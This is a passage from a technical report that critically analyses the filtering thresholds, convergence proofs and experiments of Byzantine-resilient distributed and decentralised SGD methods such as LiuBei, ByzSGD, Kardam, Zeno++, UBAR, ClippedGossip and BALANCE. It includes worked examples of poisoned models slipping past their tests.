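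$$\|\hat\theta_t-\theta_t^{\text{server}}\|\;\le\;\|\theta_{t-1}^{\text{worker}}-\theta_{t-1}^{\text{server}}\|+\eta_{t-1}\|\mathrm{MDA}-g_{t-1}\|$$

For the second part, the papers state that MDA's output differs from an honest worker's gradient by at most $(n-f)/(2f)$ times the length of that gradient. They call this a guarantee of MDA, but it resembles MDA's condition on the noise, which limits a standard deviation relative to the true gradient. That condition can hold when the claimed guarantee fails. Suppose the true gradient is 4, and of 12 honest workers six compute 6 and six compute 2. The standard deviation is 2, below the allowed $0.75\times4=3$. If eight Byzantine workers also send 6, then 14 of the 20 values are identical and MDA outputs 6. This differs by 4 from the gradient of an honest worker that computed 2, while the claimed guarantee allows a difference of at most $0.75\times2=1.5$.

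The first part starts with the gap between honest models just after an exchange. The papers put this at

$$\frac{3T(n-f)}{4f}\,\eta_0\|g_0\|$$

This is the earlier limit on drift over $T$ steps, $3\eta T\Delta$, with the honest gap $\Delta$ set to $(n-f)/(4f)$ times the gradient length. Neither paper explains that value, which is half the standard deviation that MDA's condition allows. Two independent gradients typically differ by about 1.4 standard deviations, so the gap should be larger than that standard deviation. But the formula also allows for a full interval's drift just after an exchange, when honest models should be closest.

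Adding the difference from the latest gradient, $(n-f)/(2f)$ step lengths, gives the first term in the bracket.

The remaining term adds two step lengths for each further step. The papers' only justification is that this follows by induction, but their recursion adds $3\Delta$ per step, which is 1.125 step lengths with eight Byzantine workers among 20 and 14.25 with one. A simpler explanation is that when two models each move one step length, the gap between them can grow by at most two. This holds if no gradient applied since the exchange is longer than $g_0$ and the learning rate hasn't risen. By the same reasoning, models that start an interval together end it at most $2T$ step lengths apart, so with one Byzantine worker, the papers' allowance of $14.25T$ for the starting gap is about seven times as large as it needs to be.

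The threshold also depends heavily on one mini-batch. In the earlier example, two honest workers at the same model computed gradients of 6 and 2. If they computed these gradients at an exchange, the first worker's threshold would be three times the second's for the whole interval.

The convergence proof for the synchronous systems relies on the threshold too. It argues that the honest models converge to each other because $\|g_0\|$ goes to zero, and then uses this to prove that the gradient goes to zero. This is circular, and the length of a mini-batch gradient generally doesn't go to zero anyway, because the noise remains. (A decaying learning rate would shrink the threshold without this argument.)

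### The threshold in numbers

The table gives the threshold in step lengths for 20 workers, from the first step after an exchange to the end of the interval.

| Byzantine workers allowed for | $T=333$ | $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,755 to 5,419 | 152 to 170 |
| 5 | 751 to 1,415 | 24 to 42 |
| 8 | 375 to 1,039 | 12 to 30 |

A model that moves one step length per step covers at most 333 step lengths in a 333-step interval. Right after an exchange, the filter can accept a model more than 14 times that far from the prediction when there is one Byzantine worker.

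The filter gets looser when fewer workers are Byzantine, because its formula uses the most noise that MDA can tolerate instead of the actual noise. That maximum rises as the number of Byzantine workers falls, and with $f=0$ the threshold is infinite. The corrected drift bound, by contrast, gets smaller with fewer attackers, because they can't push the servers as far apart.

Lowering the learning rate doesn't help much either. At the published interval $T=1/(3\eta l)$, the largest term becomes

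$$\frac{n-f}{4f}\cdot\frac{\|g_0\|}{l}$$

so a lower rate makes each step shorter but allows proportionally more steps. With eight Byzantine workers, $\|g_0\|=2$ and $l=1$, this term is 0.75 at any learning rate. Shortening the interval without raising the rate does tighten the filter, as the last column shows.

### What gets through

A Byzantine server can pass the distance test without computing anything. Suppose gradients haven't grown since the last exchange, so no honest model has moved more than $\tau$ step lengths. A server that keeps sending the model from that exchange is then at most $\tau$ step lengths from the prediction. The threshold is always higher than this distance, so the unchanged model passes at every step.

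A model that has moved equally far in the wrong direction also passes. Suppose training has moved the prediction from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0+v$, and the server sends $\theta_0-v$ instead. The sent model is at most $2\tau$ step lengths from the prediction. The threshold is $2\tau-2$ plus the first term in the bracket, which is at least 2 whenever $T\ge2$ and most workers are honest. The threshold is therefore at least $2\tau$, and the mirrored model passes for any permitted number of Byzantine workers.

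The attacker can do much more damage right after an exchange. With eight Byzantine workers and $T=333$, it can send a model 374 step lengths behind the exchanged one, which reverses more than a whole interval's progress. Both papers acknowledge that a model can pass the distance test while moving against the descent direction, and they rely on the Lipschitz filter to catch such a model.

The immediate harm is limited because a worker sends the servers only a gradient computed at the poisoned model, which MDA combines with the others. But one Byzantine server can mislead many workers. With four servers, an average of three of the 12 honest workers start with the Byzantine server at each step. If the poisoned models pass, these workers' three gradients join those of eight Byzantine workers, so 11 of the 20 gradients may be misleading, and MDA can handle only eight.

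The elastic consistency theorem of Nadiradze and colleagues gives no useful guarantee at this threshold. It applies when each worker's view of the model is off by at most $\eta B$. With $\eta=0.001$, $\|g_0\|=2$ and eight Byzantine workers, the threshold reaches 2.08 by the end of the interval, so $B$ is at least 2,080. For $l=1$ and the million steps that match this learning rate, the main drift term in the theorem's bound on the squared gradient is then 8.6. If no gradient is longer than 2, the squared gradient can't exceed 4 anyway.

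### When a poisoned model becomes the reference

After accepting a model, the worker bases its next prediction on it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the worker predicts 1.0 and the honest servers are at 0.9. The Byzantine server sends 1.45, and the worker accepts it. Ignoring the small movement in the next step, the honest models are now 0.55 away, so the worker rejects each of them in turn. Eventually the rotation returns to the Byzantine server, whose next model can easily pass. The attacker can keep control of the worker this way until the next exchange.

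The published threshold grows by two step lengths per step. This makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it if honest models are spread more widely than that. The limit of $f+1$ pulls per step, where $f$ now counts servers, also depends on the worker having a good reference.

A low-overhead remedy exists, though neither paper includes it. If models from $f+1$ different servers fail in the same step, at least one of those servers is honest, so the worker has made a false rejection. It should then stop the rotation, pull from all the servers and take the median, as it does at an exchange. With one Byzantine server, this takes two rejections.

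### From an average distance to a false-rejection rate

A bound on an average distance needs a margin before it can serve as a threshold, and Markov's inequality shows how much is enough. Let $X$ be the distance between the prediction and an honest model, and let $m$ be a bound on its average. For any $a>1$,

$$P(X\ge a\,m)\le\frac1a$$

If more than 1% of honest models were at least $100m$ away, those models alone would raise the average distance above the bound $m$. To guarantee at most 1% false rejections, the threshold therefore has to be $100m$.

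A bound on the average squared distance does better. If $r$ is the root of that bound, the same argument applied to squares gives

$$P(X\ge a\,r)\le\frac1{a^2}$$

and a factor of 10 is enough. The corrected drift recursion also works for root-mean-square distances, as long as $s$ is the root mean square of the noise gap, because these obey the triangle inequality too.

Both inequalities hold even for the worst possible distribution of distances. Real distances usually vary less, so a smaller factor may be enough, but only measurements can show that. A system can also accept more false rejections. In LiuBei, each false rejection requires an extra pull and a gradient computation, so a rate of 10% might be tolerable. At that rate, the factors are 10 and about 3.2.

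Clipping removes the need for a margin. If the worker and every server clip gradients to length $G$ before using them, then $\tau$ steps after a shared start, every honest model is within the earlier limit of $2\eta\tau G$. The published term also allows two step lengths per step, but it uses the length of one measured gradient instead of the guaranteed limit $G$.

The next table compares the published threshold with these alternatives, which this report introduces. The values are for 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, with $\eta=0.001$, $l=1$, $s=0.5$, $T=333$ and $\|g_0\|=G=2$. The third column comes from the corrected drift recursion with the factor $1+2f/(n-f)$, and adds one step for the difference between MDA's output and the worker's gradient. That difference is at most $n/(n-f)$ times the honest gap.

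| Steps since exchange | Published threshold | Root-mean-square bound | Ten times that bound | Clipping limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 333 | 2.08 | 0.59 | 5.9 | 1.3 |

Right after an exchange, the published threshold is about 900 times the root-mean-square bound. By the end of the interval it is only 3.5 times the bound, which is too low to guarantee a 1% rate. The clipping limit is lower than the published threshold at every step, and also lower than the threshold with the tenfold margin. It can be computed without $l$ or the noise level.

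These alternatives assume that the exchange makes all honest models identical and that the worker hasn't accepted a poisoned model since. Any gap the exchange leaves between honest models has to be added to the clipping limit. The maximum gap depends on the rule for combining models. LiuBei uses the mean around the median, which averages, for each parameter, the $n-f$ values closest to the median, including the median itself. In the earlier split, two honest servers are at 0, two are at 1 and one server is Byzantine. If the attacker sends $-9$ to the first pair and 9 to the second, the rule excludes both values and brings all four honest servers to 0.5. If it sends $-0.9$ and 1.9 instead, the averages include those values and the pairs end up 0.95 apart.

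The clipping limit still lets frozen and mirrored models through, because it allows for honest models that move in opposite directions. It does limit how far they can be from the prediction, to at most 0.04 with an exchange every ten steps and no leftover gap. With 20 workers and four servers, exchanging this often adds about 7% to the number of messages.

### The experiments with Byzantine servers

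El Mhamdi and colleagues tested LiuBei in 2019 with four servers, one of them Byzantine, and exchanges every 333 steps. They trained a small image classifier with 1.76 million parameters on CIFAR-10. The Byzantine server used four attacks:

- It multiplied the correct model by a negative number.
- It set a random 10% of the parameters to zero.
- It replaced the parameters with random numbers.
- It multiplied every parameter by 1.035.

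Under each attack, training reached the same accuracy as without one. Some poisoned models passed one of the two filters, but none passed both.

None of these attacks is adapted to the threshold. The first three usually change a model drastically. The last is subtler and moves the model by 3.5% of its length. At a threshold of 0.75, the distance test alone would miss this change in any model whose length is below about 21. The papers don't report the lengths of their models or which filter caught which attack, so the results don't show how much the distance test contributed.

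The experiments also didn't test the drift bound. The papers report attacks by workers separately from attacks by servers. When all workers are honest, synchronous servers don't drift, even if some workers have accepted poisoned models, so the threshold doesn't need to allow for drift.

The same is true of the main measurement of false rejections. With no attack, the two filters together rejected fewer than 1% of honest models over 500 steps, for every interval up to 333. In such a run, a worker's reference is exactly the servers' previous model, so the prediction can be wrong only by one step's difference in gradients. When the published threshold allows for eight Byzantine workers, that difference would have to be at least 375 times the length of $g_0$ to exceed it, so the few rejections almost certainly came from the Lipschitz filter.

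El-Mhamdi and colleagues repeated the measurement with a Byzantine server. False rejections stayed at or below 3.5% for most attacks. The reversed-model attack wasted up to 25% of the bandwidth, especially when the servers worked separately for 50 steps or more. They attribute the 25% to one in four servers being Byzantine. That explanation fits correct rejections of the Byzantine server's models better than false rejections of honest ones, so the figure may mix the two. That ratio also means they used four servers, although ByzSGD's own condition requires five.

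The speed gain is easier to establish. LiuBei processed up to about 70% more updates per second than GuanYu, and synchronous ByzSGD had a similar advantage over the asynchronous version. The gain was larger for larger models, where communication takes up more of the training time. Even without an attack, both systems lost about 5% in final accuracy compared with unprotected TensorFlow, a standard training framework. The papers attribute this loss to robust aggregation, which brings training only close to a minimum. LiuBei took about 24% longer than TensorFlow to reach a given accuracy, and the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer. In the conference version of the ByzSGD paper, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2020) reported throughput overheads of 24% to 176% for the synchronous system and 28% to 220% for the asynchronous one.

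## Adding a test of how fast the gradient changes

A model that has stood still or moved the wrong way can be close enough to a worker's prediction to pass the distance test. LiuBei and ByzSGD therefore add the Lipschitz filter, which compares the change in the gradient with the distance the model should have moved. The idea comes from Kardam, a system for rejecting bad gradients that Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues presented in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (2018). Kardam has one reliable server, which updates the model as soon as a gradient arrives, so it cannot compare that gradient with others from the same step.

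### Kardam's coefficient and cut-off

When worker $p$ sends a gradient $g_p$, the server computes an empirical Lipschitz coefficient:

$$k=\frac{\|g_p-g_q\|}{\|\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\|}$$

Here $g_q$ is the gradient used in the latest update, which moved the model from $\theta_{t-1}$ to $\theta_t$. If the model has barely moved, two honestly computed gradients should be similar. A gradient that an attacker has multiplied by $-10$ gives a much higher coefficient.

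The true Lipschitz constant is unknown, so the server sets the cut-off from the workers' coefficients. Each worker's coefficient is based on its last two gradients and the two models at which it computed them. The cut-off is the $(n-f)/n$ quantile of the $n$ coefficients. With ten workers, three of them possibly Byzantine, this is the seventh-lowest value. If three attackers have enormous coefficients, the cut-off is the highest honest value, and if theirs are zero, it is the fourth-lowest honest value, so the attackers can't move it outside the range of honest values.

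The drawback is that the filter steadily rejects honest gradients, about 30% of them when all ten workers are honest. Attackers can also send gradients with tiny coefficients, which lowers the cut-off until only four of the seven honest workers pass. Damaskinos and colleagues add that the filter tends to reject workers that are unusually fast or slow. A gradient that is eight updates old can differ from a fresh one by eight steps' worth of change, but the server divides by the length of only one step.

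### The frequency filter

A fast attacker could still flood the server with gradients that pass the test. Damaskinos and colleagues prove that no asynchronous method can withstand even one Byzantine worker if delays are unlimited and one worker may supply any number of updates in a row. Kardam's frequency filter therefore checks each new gradient together with the last $2f$ accepted ones, and rejects it if any $f$ workers account for more than $f$ of these $2f+1$. This ensures that at least $f+1$ of any $2f+1$ consecutive updates come from honest workers.

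When $f=3$, this rule requires all seven gradients to come from different workers. If one worker appeared twice, that worker and two others on the list would account for at least four gradients, which is over the limit. If the three Byzantine workers in a group of ten stop sending, the server has to wait for each of the seven honest workers in turn, so the slowest one limits the speed of training. With nine workers, only six would be left and training would stop, which is why Kardam can't work if a third or more of the workers are Byzantine. According to a footnote in the paper, the filter may be too harsh for asynchronous training. THROTTLE, by contrast, accepts repeated gradients but gives them less weight.

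### Damping, guarantee and experiments

Kardam also multiplies each accepted gradient by a factor that falls with its staleness $\tau$, such as $e^{-0.2\tau}$. In tests on CIFAR-100 with an average delay of 12 updates, asynchronous SGD diverged without such a factor. The factor $e^{-0.2\tau}$, which is 0.09 at that delay, worked better than $1/(1+\tau)$, the factor from an earlier method. A steeper factor, $e^{-0.5\tau}$, slowed training because it gave stale gradients almost no weight. With longer delays, $1/(1+\tau)$ worked better than Kardam's exponential factor.

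The filters require little computation. The work per update grows as $d+fn$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and is usually much larger than $fn$.

The convergence guarantee is weak. Damaskinos and colleagues describe Kardam as converging almost surely, but their bound on the average squared gradient contains a part that doesn't shrink with more training:

$$(\sigma+lD)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level from before, and the paper introduces $D$ as the radius beyond which the loss must slope back towards the origin. With $\sigma=1.9$, $l=1$ and $D$ as small as 1, this floor is 8.4, but no squared gradient in the running example exceeds 4.

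The experiments provide little evidence about security. Most of them used ten honest workers and a Kardam server configured to tolerate three Byzantine workers. This is one worker too few for the theorem, which requires more than $3f+1$. The filter rejected 19.6% or 27.9% of the gradients, depending on the damping, which is close to the expected 30%. In the only attack, three workers multiplied their gradients by $-10$, and the filter rejected all of them. Damaskinos and colleagues argue that nobody can test every attack, so they rely on the proof to establish resilience and use the experiments mainly to measure overhead.

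### The same ratio for pulled models

In LiuBei and ByzSGD, each worker applies the test to a model that it pulls from a server. From its model $\theta_t$, its gradient $g_t$, its prediction $\hat\theta_{t+1}$ and the gradient $g_{t+1}$ at the pulled model, it computes the coefficient

$$k=\frac{\|g_{t+1}-g_t\|}{\|\hat\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|}=\frac{\|g_{t+1}-g_t\|}{\eta_t\|g_t\|}$$

It accepts the model if $k$ is at most the $(n-f)/n$ quantile of its past coefficients, where $n$ and $f$ now refer to servers.

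For example, with four servers, one of them Byzantine, the cut-off is the 75% quantile. Suppose a worker has recorded eight coefficients: 3.1, 3.4, 3.7, 3.9, 4.1, 4.4, 4.8 and 5.6. The cut-off is then the sixth-lowest, 4.4. The loss is $2\theta^2$, the worker is at $\theta=1$ with a gradient of 4, and the learning rate is 0.1, so a step has length 0.4 and the worker predicts 0.6. The table shows five models that a server might send, ignoring the noise in the new gradient.

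| Pulled model | Gradient there | Coefficient | Distance from prediction, in step lengths | Lipschitz filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 2.4 | 4 | 0 | accepts |
| 1 (unchanged) | 4 | 0 | 1 | accepts |
| 1.4 (mirrored) | 5.6 | 4 | 2 | accepts |
| $-0.6$ | $-2.4$ | 16 | 3 | rejects |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 11 | rejects |

The distance test would accept all five models at the earlier threshold of at least 375 step lengths, so the Lipschitz filter catches two that the distance test misses.

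The worker divides by the size of its own predicted step rather than by the distance to the pulled model, and neither paper explains why. Dividing by the distance would give every model on this loss a coefficient of 4, including the one at 5. The printed formula avoids this, but it limits the change in the gradient instead of estimating the Lipschitz constant. Here the limit is $4.4\times0.4=1.76$, so the worker accepts any model between 0.56 and 1.44.

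The filter needs more than $3f$ servers because it should accept about $n-f$ of every $n$ pulled models. Byzantine servers can make sure that their own models are among them, which leaves $n-2f$ honest ones. These outnumber the $f$ Byzantine ones only if $n>3f$. With three servers, one of them Byzantine, a worker could accept equal numbers of honest and Byzantine models. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that robust aggregation of models would need only $n>2f$ but would require more communication.

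### Whether the two tests close the gap

Both papers argue that neither test is enough on its own. A distant model can have an ordinary Lipschitz coefficient. For example, some weights in an image classifier may connect to a pixel that is always black, so a server could set such a weight to 1,000 without changing the gradient on the worker's images. The Lipschitz filter would accept this model, but a reasonable distance threshold would reject it. Conversely, El-Mhamdi and colleagues state that the Lipschitz filter will catch a nearby model that moves the wrong way.

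The mirrored model in the table disproves this. It moves uphill, from 1 to 1.4, and passes both tests. The coefficient measures only the size of the gradient's change, and on a bowl-shaped loss a step uphill changes the gradient by as much as an equal step downhill. The two papers did not test this attack. Their reversed-model attack usually moves the model much farther than one step in the wrong direction.

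The unchanged model passes too, because the filter has no lower limit. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect attacks like this, which slow training without producing suspicious gradients. They argue that training still progresses because other workers pull honest models in the same step.

After a worker accepts one Byzantine model, the Lipschitz filter can make it reject the honest servers. Suppose the worker accepts 1.4, while the honest servers continue from 0.6 to 0.36. The worker's gradient is now 5.6 and its next step is 0.56 long. The gradient at the honest model is 1.44, so the coefficient is $(5.6-1.44)/0.56=7.4$, and the worker rejects all three honest servers. When it returns to the Byzantine server, that server can send 1.96, which again has a coefficient of 4. As with the distance test, the attacker can keep control of the worker until the next exchange, but here it can do so even if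 the distance threshold is generous. Pulling from all the servers after $f+1$ rejections also fixes this.

### Noise in the ratio

The two gradients in the coefficient normally come from different mini-batches, so they differ even if the model hasn't moved. With a noise gap of $s$, the coefficient can reach about

$$l+\frac{s}{\eta\|g_t\|}$$

For the earlier values $l=1$, $s=0.5$, $\eta=0.001$ and $\|g_t\|=2$, the first term is 1 and the second is 250, so the filter measures almost only noise. If the noise is independent of the change in the true gradient, their squares add, and a poisoned model would have to change the true gradient by about 0.23 to raise a typical coefficient by 10%. Such a model is at least 115 step lengths away, even in the most sharply curved direction.

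The noise term also depends on the learning rate. When the rate halves, honest coefficients almost double, and many of them exceed a cut-off based on earlier steps. Whether the worker can recover depends on which coefficients it records, and the papers are ambiguous about this. The formula uses all previous coefficients, while the explanation refers to previous correct models. If the worker records only accepted coefficients, no new entry can exceed the cut-off, so the cut-off can never rise.

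A worker could remove much of the noise by computing both gradients from the same mini-batch. On the toy loss $2(\theta-x)^2$, the noise then cancels exactly. This takes one extra gradient computation per step, because the worker has to evaluate its old model on the new data.

The published false-rejection rate of less than 1% is surprisingly low. With four servers and one declared Byzantine, the filter should reject about a quarter of honest models if their coefficients vary around a steady level. Perhaps the coefficients fell during training, so that high values from the first steps kept the cut-off above nearly all later ones. The cut-off would then also have made it easier for an attacker's models to pass. The paper doesn't report the coefficients, so this is a guess.

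### A median rule without a Lipschitz constant

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Distributed Learning*, use a related test for synchronous training with one reliable server. In each step, the server takes the coordinate-wise median $u_t$ of all the gradients. It keeps a worker's gradient $g$ only if, in every coordinate $j$,

$$|g_j-u_{t-1,j}|\le\gamma\,|u_{t,j}-u_{t-1,j}|$$

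The server then averages the gradients it has kept. Dividing both sides by the model's movement in that coordinate would turn them into Lipschitz coefficients, but the divisor is the same on both sides and cancels. The server also doesn't need to know $l$ or the number of attackers. The method tolerates up to just under half of the workers being Byzantine, and its computation grows only linearly with the number of workers.

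With $\gamma = 10$, as in the experiments, the server accepts values from 0.8 to 1.2 in a coordinate whose median moves from 1.00 to 1.02. When 18 of 40 workers sent large reversed gradients, a network trained with this method to recognize handwritten digits reached 85% accuracy, while networks trained with the other methods compared stayed below 30%. A simpler classifier's accuracy fell from 87.5% without attackers to 83.2% with 18.

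These results are hard to reconcile with the printed rule. Suppose the true gradient stays the same from one step to the next, and 40 honest workers have independent, normally distributed errors. The median then moves so little that an honest gradient breaks the rule in about a fifth of the coordinates. The rule rejects a gradient for a single violation, so almost no honest gradient would pass in a network with thousands of parameters. The code may have applied the rule to each coordinate separately.

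The theoretical guarantee is weak at this setting. Yang and colleagues prove convergence only to a region where the gradient's norm may be slightly more than $3+2\gamma$ times the noise level. For $\gamma=10$ and a noise level of 1.9, the norm could still be about 44.

### Scoring updates on trusted data

*Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) objects that Kardam's threat model is too weak. Kardam has to match each gradient to the worker that sent it, and a Byzantine worker might fake its identity. The threat model of LiuBei and ByzSGD rules out forged identities. Authentication is standard, but the objection is more serious for an open training run, which can't easily stop one person from joining under many names.

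Xie and colleagues also criticize Kardam for assuming limited delays and an honest majority in every run of $2f+1$ gradients, but this partly misreads the design. Damaskinos and colleagues explicitly allow unlimited delays, and Kardam's frequency filter enforces the honest majority by rejecting gradients. The better criticism is that rejecting them can leave the server waiting for slow workers.

Zeno++ gives up on comparing workers and instead scores each gradient on a small set of trusted data at the server. The server computes a gradient $v$ on that data and rescales the worker's gradient $g$ to the same length. It accepts $g$ if

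$$\eta\,\langle v,g\rangle-\rho\|g\|^2\ge-\eta\,\epsilon$$

The inner product $\langle v,g\rangle$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step along $-g$ should lower the loss on the trusted data. The constant $\rho$ penalizes long steps, and $\epsilon$ allows some leeway. To save computation, the server recomputes $v$ only every ten updates or so.

With the experiments' settings, $\eta=0.1$, $\rho=0.002$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the test requires the cosine of the angle between $v$ and $g$ to be at least $0.02-0.1/\|v\|^2$. When $\|v\|=2$, the worker's gradient can be at most about 90° from $v$. Once $\|v\|$ falls below about 0.31, even an exactly reversed gradient passes. The rescaling limits the damage, because the step is then at most 0.031 long. The convergence proof avoids this case by assuming that $v$ never becomes shorter than some fixed limit. The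 proof doesn't limit the number of Byzantine workers or their delays.

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 with ten workers and 2,500 trusted images. When four workers multiplied their gradients by $-10$, training was only slightly slower than asynchronous SGD without an attack. With eight attackers, training still made reasonable progress, although Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest gradients. Training on the trusted images alone did worse than Zeno++.

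In the same tests, Kardam rejected all the Byzantine gradients but also nearly 99% of the honest ones. Four of the ten workers were attackers, which is more than Kardam's guarantee covers, so the tests don't fairly assess that guarantee. The frequency filter might explain why so many honest gradients were rejected. If Xie and colleagues set it for four attackers, any nine consecutive updates had to come from nine different workers. Only six workers were honest, so training would have stopped after at most six updates. Without an attack, Kardam made progress, but more slowly than Zeno++.

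Scoring on trusted data could also close part of the gap in LiuBei, where each worker can trust its own data. In the table's example, the loss is 2 at the worker's current model, 0.72 at the honest model and 3.92 at the mirrored one. The worker already obtains the loss at the pulled model when it computes the gradient there, so for a fair comparison it only has to evaluate its current model on the same mini-batch. The unchanged model is harder to catch, because the worker would have to require the loss to fall at every step. With $\eta=0.001$ and a gradient of length 2, an honest step lowers the loss by only about 0.004, and mini-batch noise can easily hide that.

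## Setting the threshold from a machine's own model when there is no server

In decentralised training, each machine trains its own model and exchanges it with a few neighbours. There is no server model to predict, and the median of the neighbours' models is unreliable because most of these few neighbours may be Byzantine. The three main rules for this setting therefore compare each received model with the receiver's own.

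In each round, machine $i$ trains locally, receives its neighbours' models $x_j$ and moves from its own model $x_i$ to

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=\alpha x_i+(1-\alpha)R_i$$

where $R_i$ combines the neighbours' models and $\alpha$ is the weight of the machine's own model, often 0.5. If $R_i$ is a plain average, one attacker can control the whole network. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove this for machines that weight themselves and their neighbours equally. If every machine has ten neighbours, each link divides a disturbance by 11. To shift a machine two links away by a vector $v$, the attacker adds $121v$ to the model it sends and waits two rounds.

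All three rules assume that the honest machines would still form a connected network without the Byzantine ones.

### UBAR: distance first, then loss

Guo and colleagues propose a rule called UBAR, which has two stages. Machine $i$ first keeps the fraction $\rho_i$ of its neighbours whose models are nearest to its own. It then computes the loss of each remaining model on a random training sample $\xi$, and keeps those that do at least as well as its own:

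$$L(x_j;\xi)\le L(x_i;\xi)$$

It averages the survivors, or takes the model with the lowest loss if none pass.

UBAR ranks neighbours' models by distance instead of applying a distance threshold, so it makes no assumption about the size of honest drift. However, the machine needs to know $\rho_i$, the honest share of its neighbours. Guo and colleagues suggest that a machine without this knowledge should assume a single honest neighbour, so only the nearest model reaches the loss test. With ten neighbours and $\rho_i=0.4$, the setting in their experiments, the machine discards six models even if all ten neighbours are honest.

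An attacker can exploit the ranking by returning the receiver's own model. The copy has a distance of zero and an equal loss, so it passes both stages. Four such attackers among ten neighbours fill all four places, and the receiver learns nothing from the other six. After the first round, the reference model also contains models that the receiver has accepted, which weakens Guo and colleagues' argument that attackers can never manipulate it because it comes from local training.

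The paper proves only that UBAR's computation grows linearly with the number of neighbours. It does not prove the abstract's claim that every honest machine can train a correct model, and it assumes that all machines draw their data from the same distribution. In experiments with 30 honest machines, UBAR withstood three attacks on two image datasets, even when half of all machines were Byzantine. Combining the models took UBAR 0.55 seconds per round, while a rule that compares every pair of neighbours took 4.36 seconds.

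### Self-centred clipping: shorten the difference

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, reject no model at all. If a neighbour's model is farther away than a radius $r_i$, the machine shortens the difference to $r_i$:

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=x_i+\sum_j W_{ij}\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{r_i}{\|x_j-x_i\|}\right)(x_j-x_i)$$

The weights $W_{ij}$, including the machine's own, add up to 1. If Byzantine neighbours hold a total weight of $\delta$, they can move the machine's model by at most $\delta r_i$ per round, where $r_i$ is the radius. For example, if two of ten neighbours are Byzantine, each neighbour has a weight of 1/11, and the radius is 0.5, those two can move the model by at most about 0.09 per round.

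The method adapts a rule from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) that clips differences from a chosen starting point. In the original rule, one clipping step is enough if the starting point is close to the honest average. In the decentralised version, each machine uses its own model as the starting point.

The analysis presumes a limit $D$ on the root-mean-square distance between the honest models and their average. He and colleagues prove that, with a suitable radius, one exchange reduces this distance to at most

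$$\left(1-\nu+c\sqrt{\delta}\right)D$$

Here $\nu$ measures how well connected the honest machines are, from 0 for a disconnected network to 1 for a complete one, $\delta$ is the largest Byzantine weight at any honest machine, and $c$ is a constant. The guarantee is useful only if $\nu>c\sqrt\delta$. One of the test networks, with ten honest machines, has $\nu=0.084$, so $\delta$ would have to be below 0.7% even if $c$ were 1. Clipping worked well in that test although the two attackers held far more weight than this, so the theorem's condition seems stricter than necessary.

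For training, He and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls to the order of $\delta\zeta^2/\nu^2$, where $\zeta$ measures how much the honest machines' data differ. This limit is zero when their data are identical. The proof requires $\delta$ to be at most of the order of $\nu^2$.

A machine doesn't know $D$, so He and colleagues also give a practical rule. The machine takes its nearest neighbours up to a total weight of $1-\delta$ and sets

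$$r_i=\sqrt{\sum_{j\ \text{near}}W_{ij}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2}$$

This requires an estimate of $\delta$. Suppose all ten neighbours are honest, each at a distance of 1.0 with a weight of 1/11, and $\delta=0.2$. The machine counts eight of them and gets a radius of 0.85, so it shortens all ten differences by 15%, which slows agreement a little but doesn't exclude any neighbour.

The evidence is mixed on how much the clipping threshold matters. In small experiments on handwritten digits, He and colleagues found similar accuracy for fixed thresholds from 0.1 to 10. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) argues that the threshold is as central to clipping as the step-size schedule is to SGD.

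### BALANCE: a radius proportional to the model's length

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, return to rejection. In their method, BALANCE, machine $i$ accepts a neighbour's model in round $t$ of $N$ if

$$\|x_i-x_j\|\le\gamma\,e^{-\kappa t/N}\,\|x_i\|$$

It then averages the accepted models. With the default values $\gamma=0.3$ and $\kappa=1$, the radius shrinks from 30% to 11% of the length of the machine's own model.

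The rule depends on honest models differing by no more than this fraction of their length and moving closer together as training proceeds. A machine can compute the radius without the Lipschitz constant, the noise level or the number of attackers. But a model's length has little to do with drift. In the one-parameter example from earlier, two honest machines are at 0.4 and 0.8. Their initial radii are 0.12 and 0.24, so each rejects the other. If the minimum were at 10 instead of 0, the same machines would be at 10.4 and 10.8, with radii above 3, and would accept each other.

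Independent random starting models are also a problem because, like independent gradient errors, they are usually about 1.4 times their length apart, far outside the radius. Fang and colleagues report that BALANCE still works when machines start from different models, which is hard to explain unless those models were fairly similar.

The main theorem for non-convex losses bounds the average squared gradient by

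$$\frac{2(L(x_i^0)-L^*)}{\eta N}+4l\eta\sigma^2+\frac{4\gamma(1-\alpha)\,\bar G\,\psi}{\eta}$$

where $L^*$ is the loss at a point with zero gradient, $\bar G$ limits the length of the true gradient and $\psi$ limits the length of the model. Fang and colleagues conclude that attacks do not hurt the convergence rate. However, the last term doesn't shrink with more training. At the default settings and the learning rate of 0.0003 used for handwritten digits, it equals $2{,}000\,\bar G\psi$. The squared gradient cannot exceed $\bar G^2$ anyway, so the theorem is informative only if the gradient can be more than 2,000 times as long as the model.

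The last term also disappears when a machine ignores its neighbours ($\alpha=1$). The proof treats every accepted model, even an honest one, as a disturbance and assumes that all machines have the same kind of data, so it cannot show any benefit from collaboration. In the experiments, where machines had different data, the error rate was 0.29 for training alone and 0.10 for collaboration. The theorem doesn't help with choosing $\kappa$ either, because it replaces the shrinking radius with its starting value.

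### A radius that shrinks too fast, and one that shrinks too slowly

Suppose a machine's model stays at length 10 for 2,000 rounds. With the default settings, its radius falls from 3.0 to 1.1. In each round, the machines take 20 local steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and gradients clipped to length 2. Under the earlier limit $2\eta TG$, the models of two honest machines can move up to 0.8 farther apart per round.

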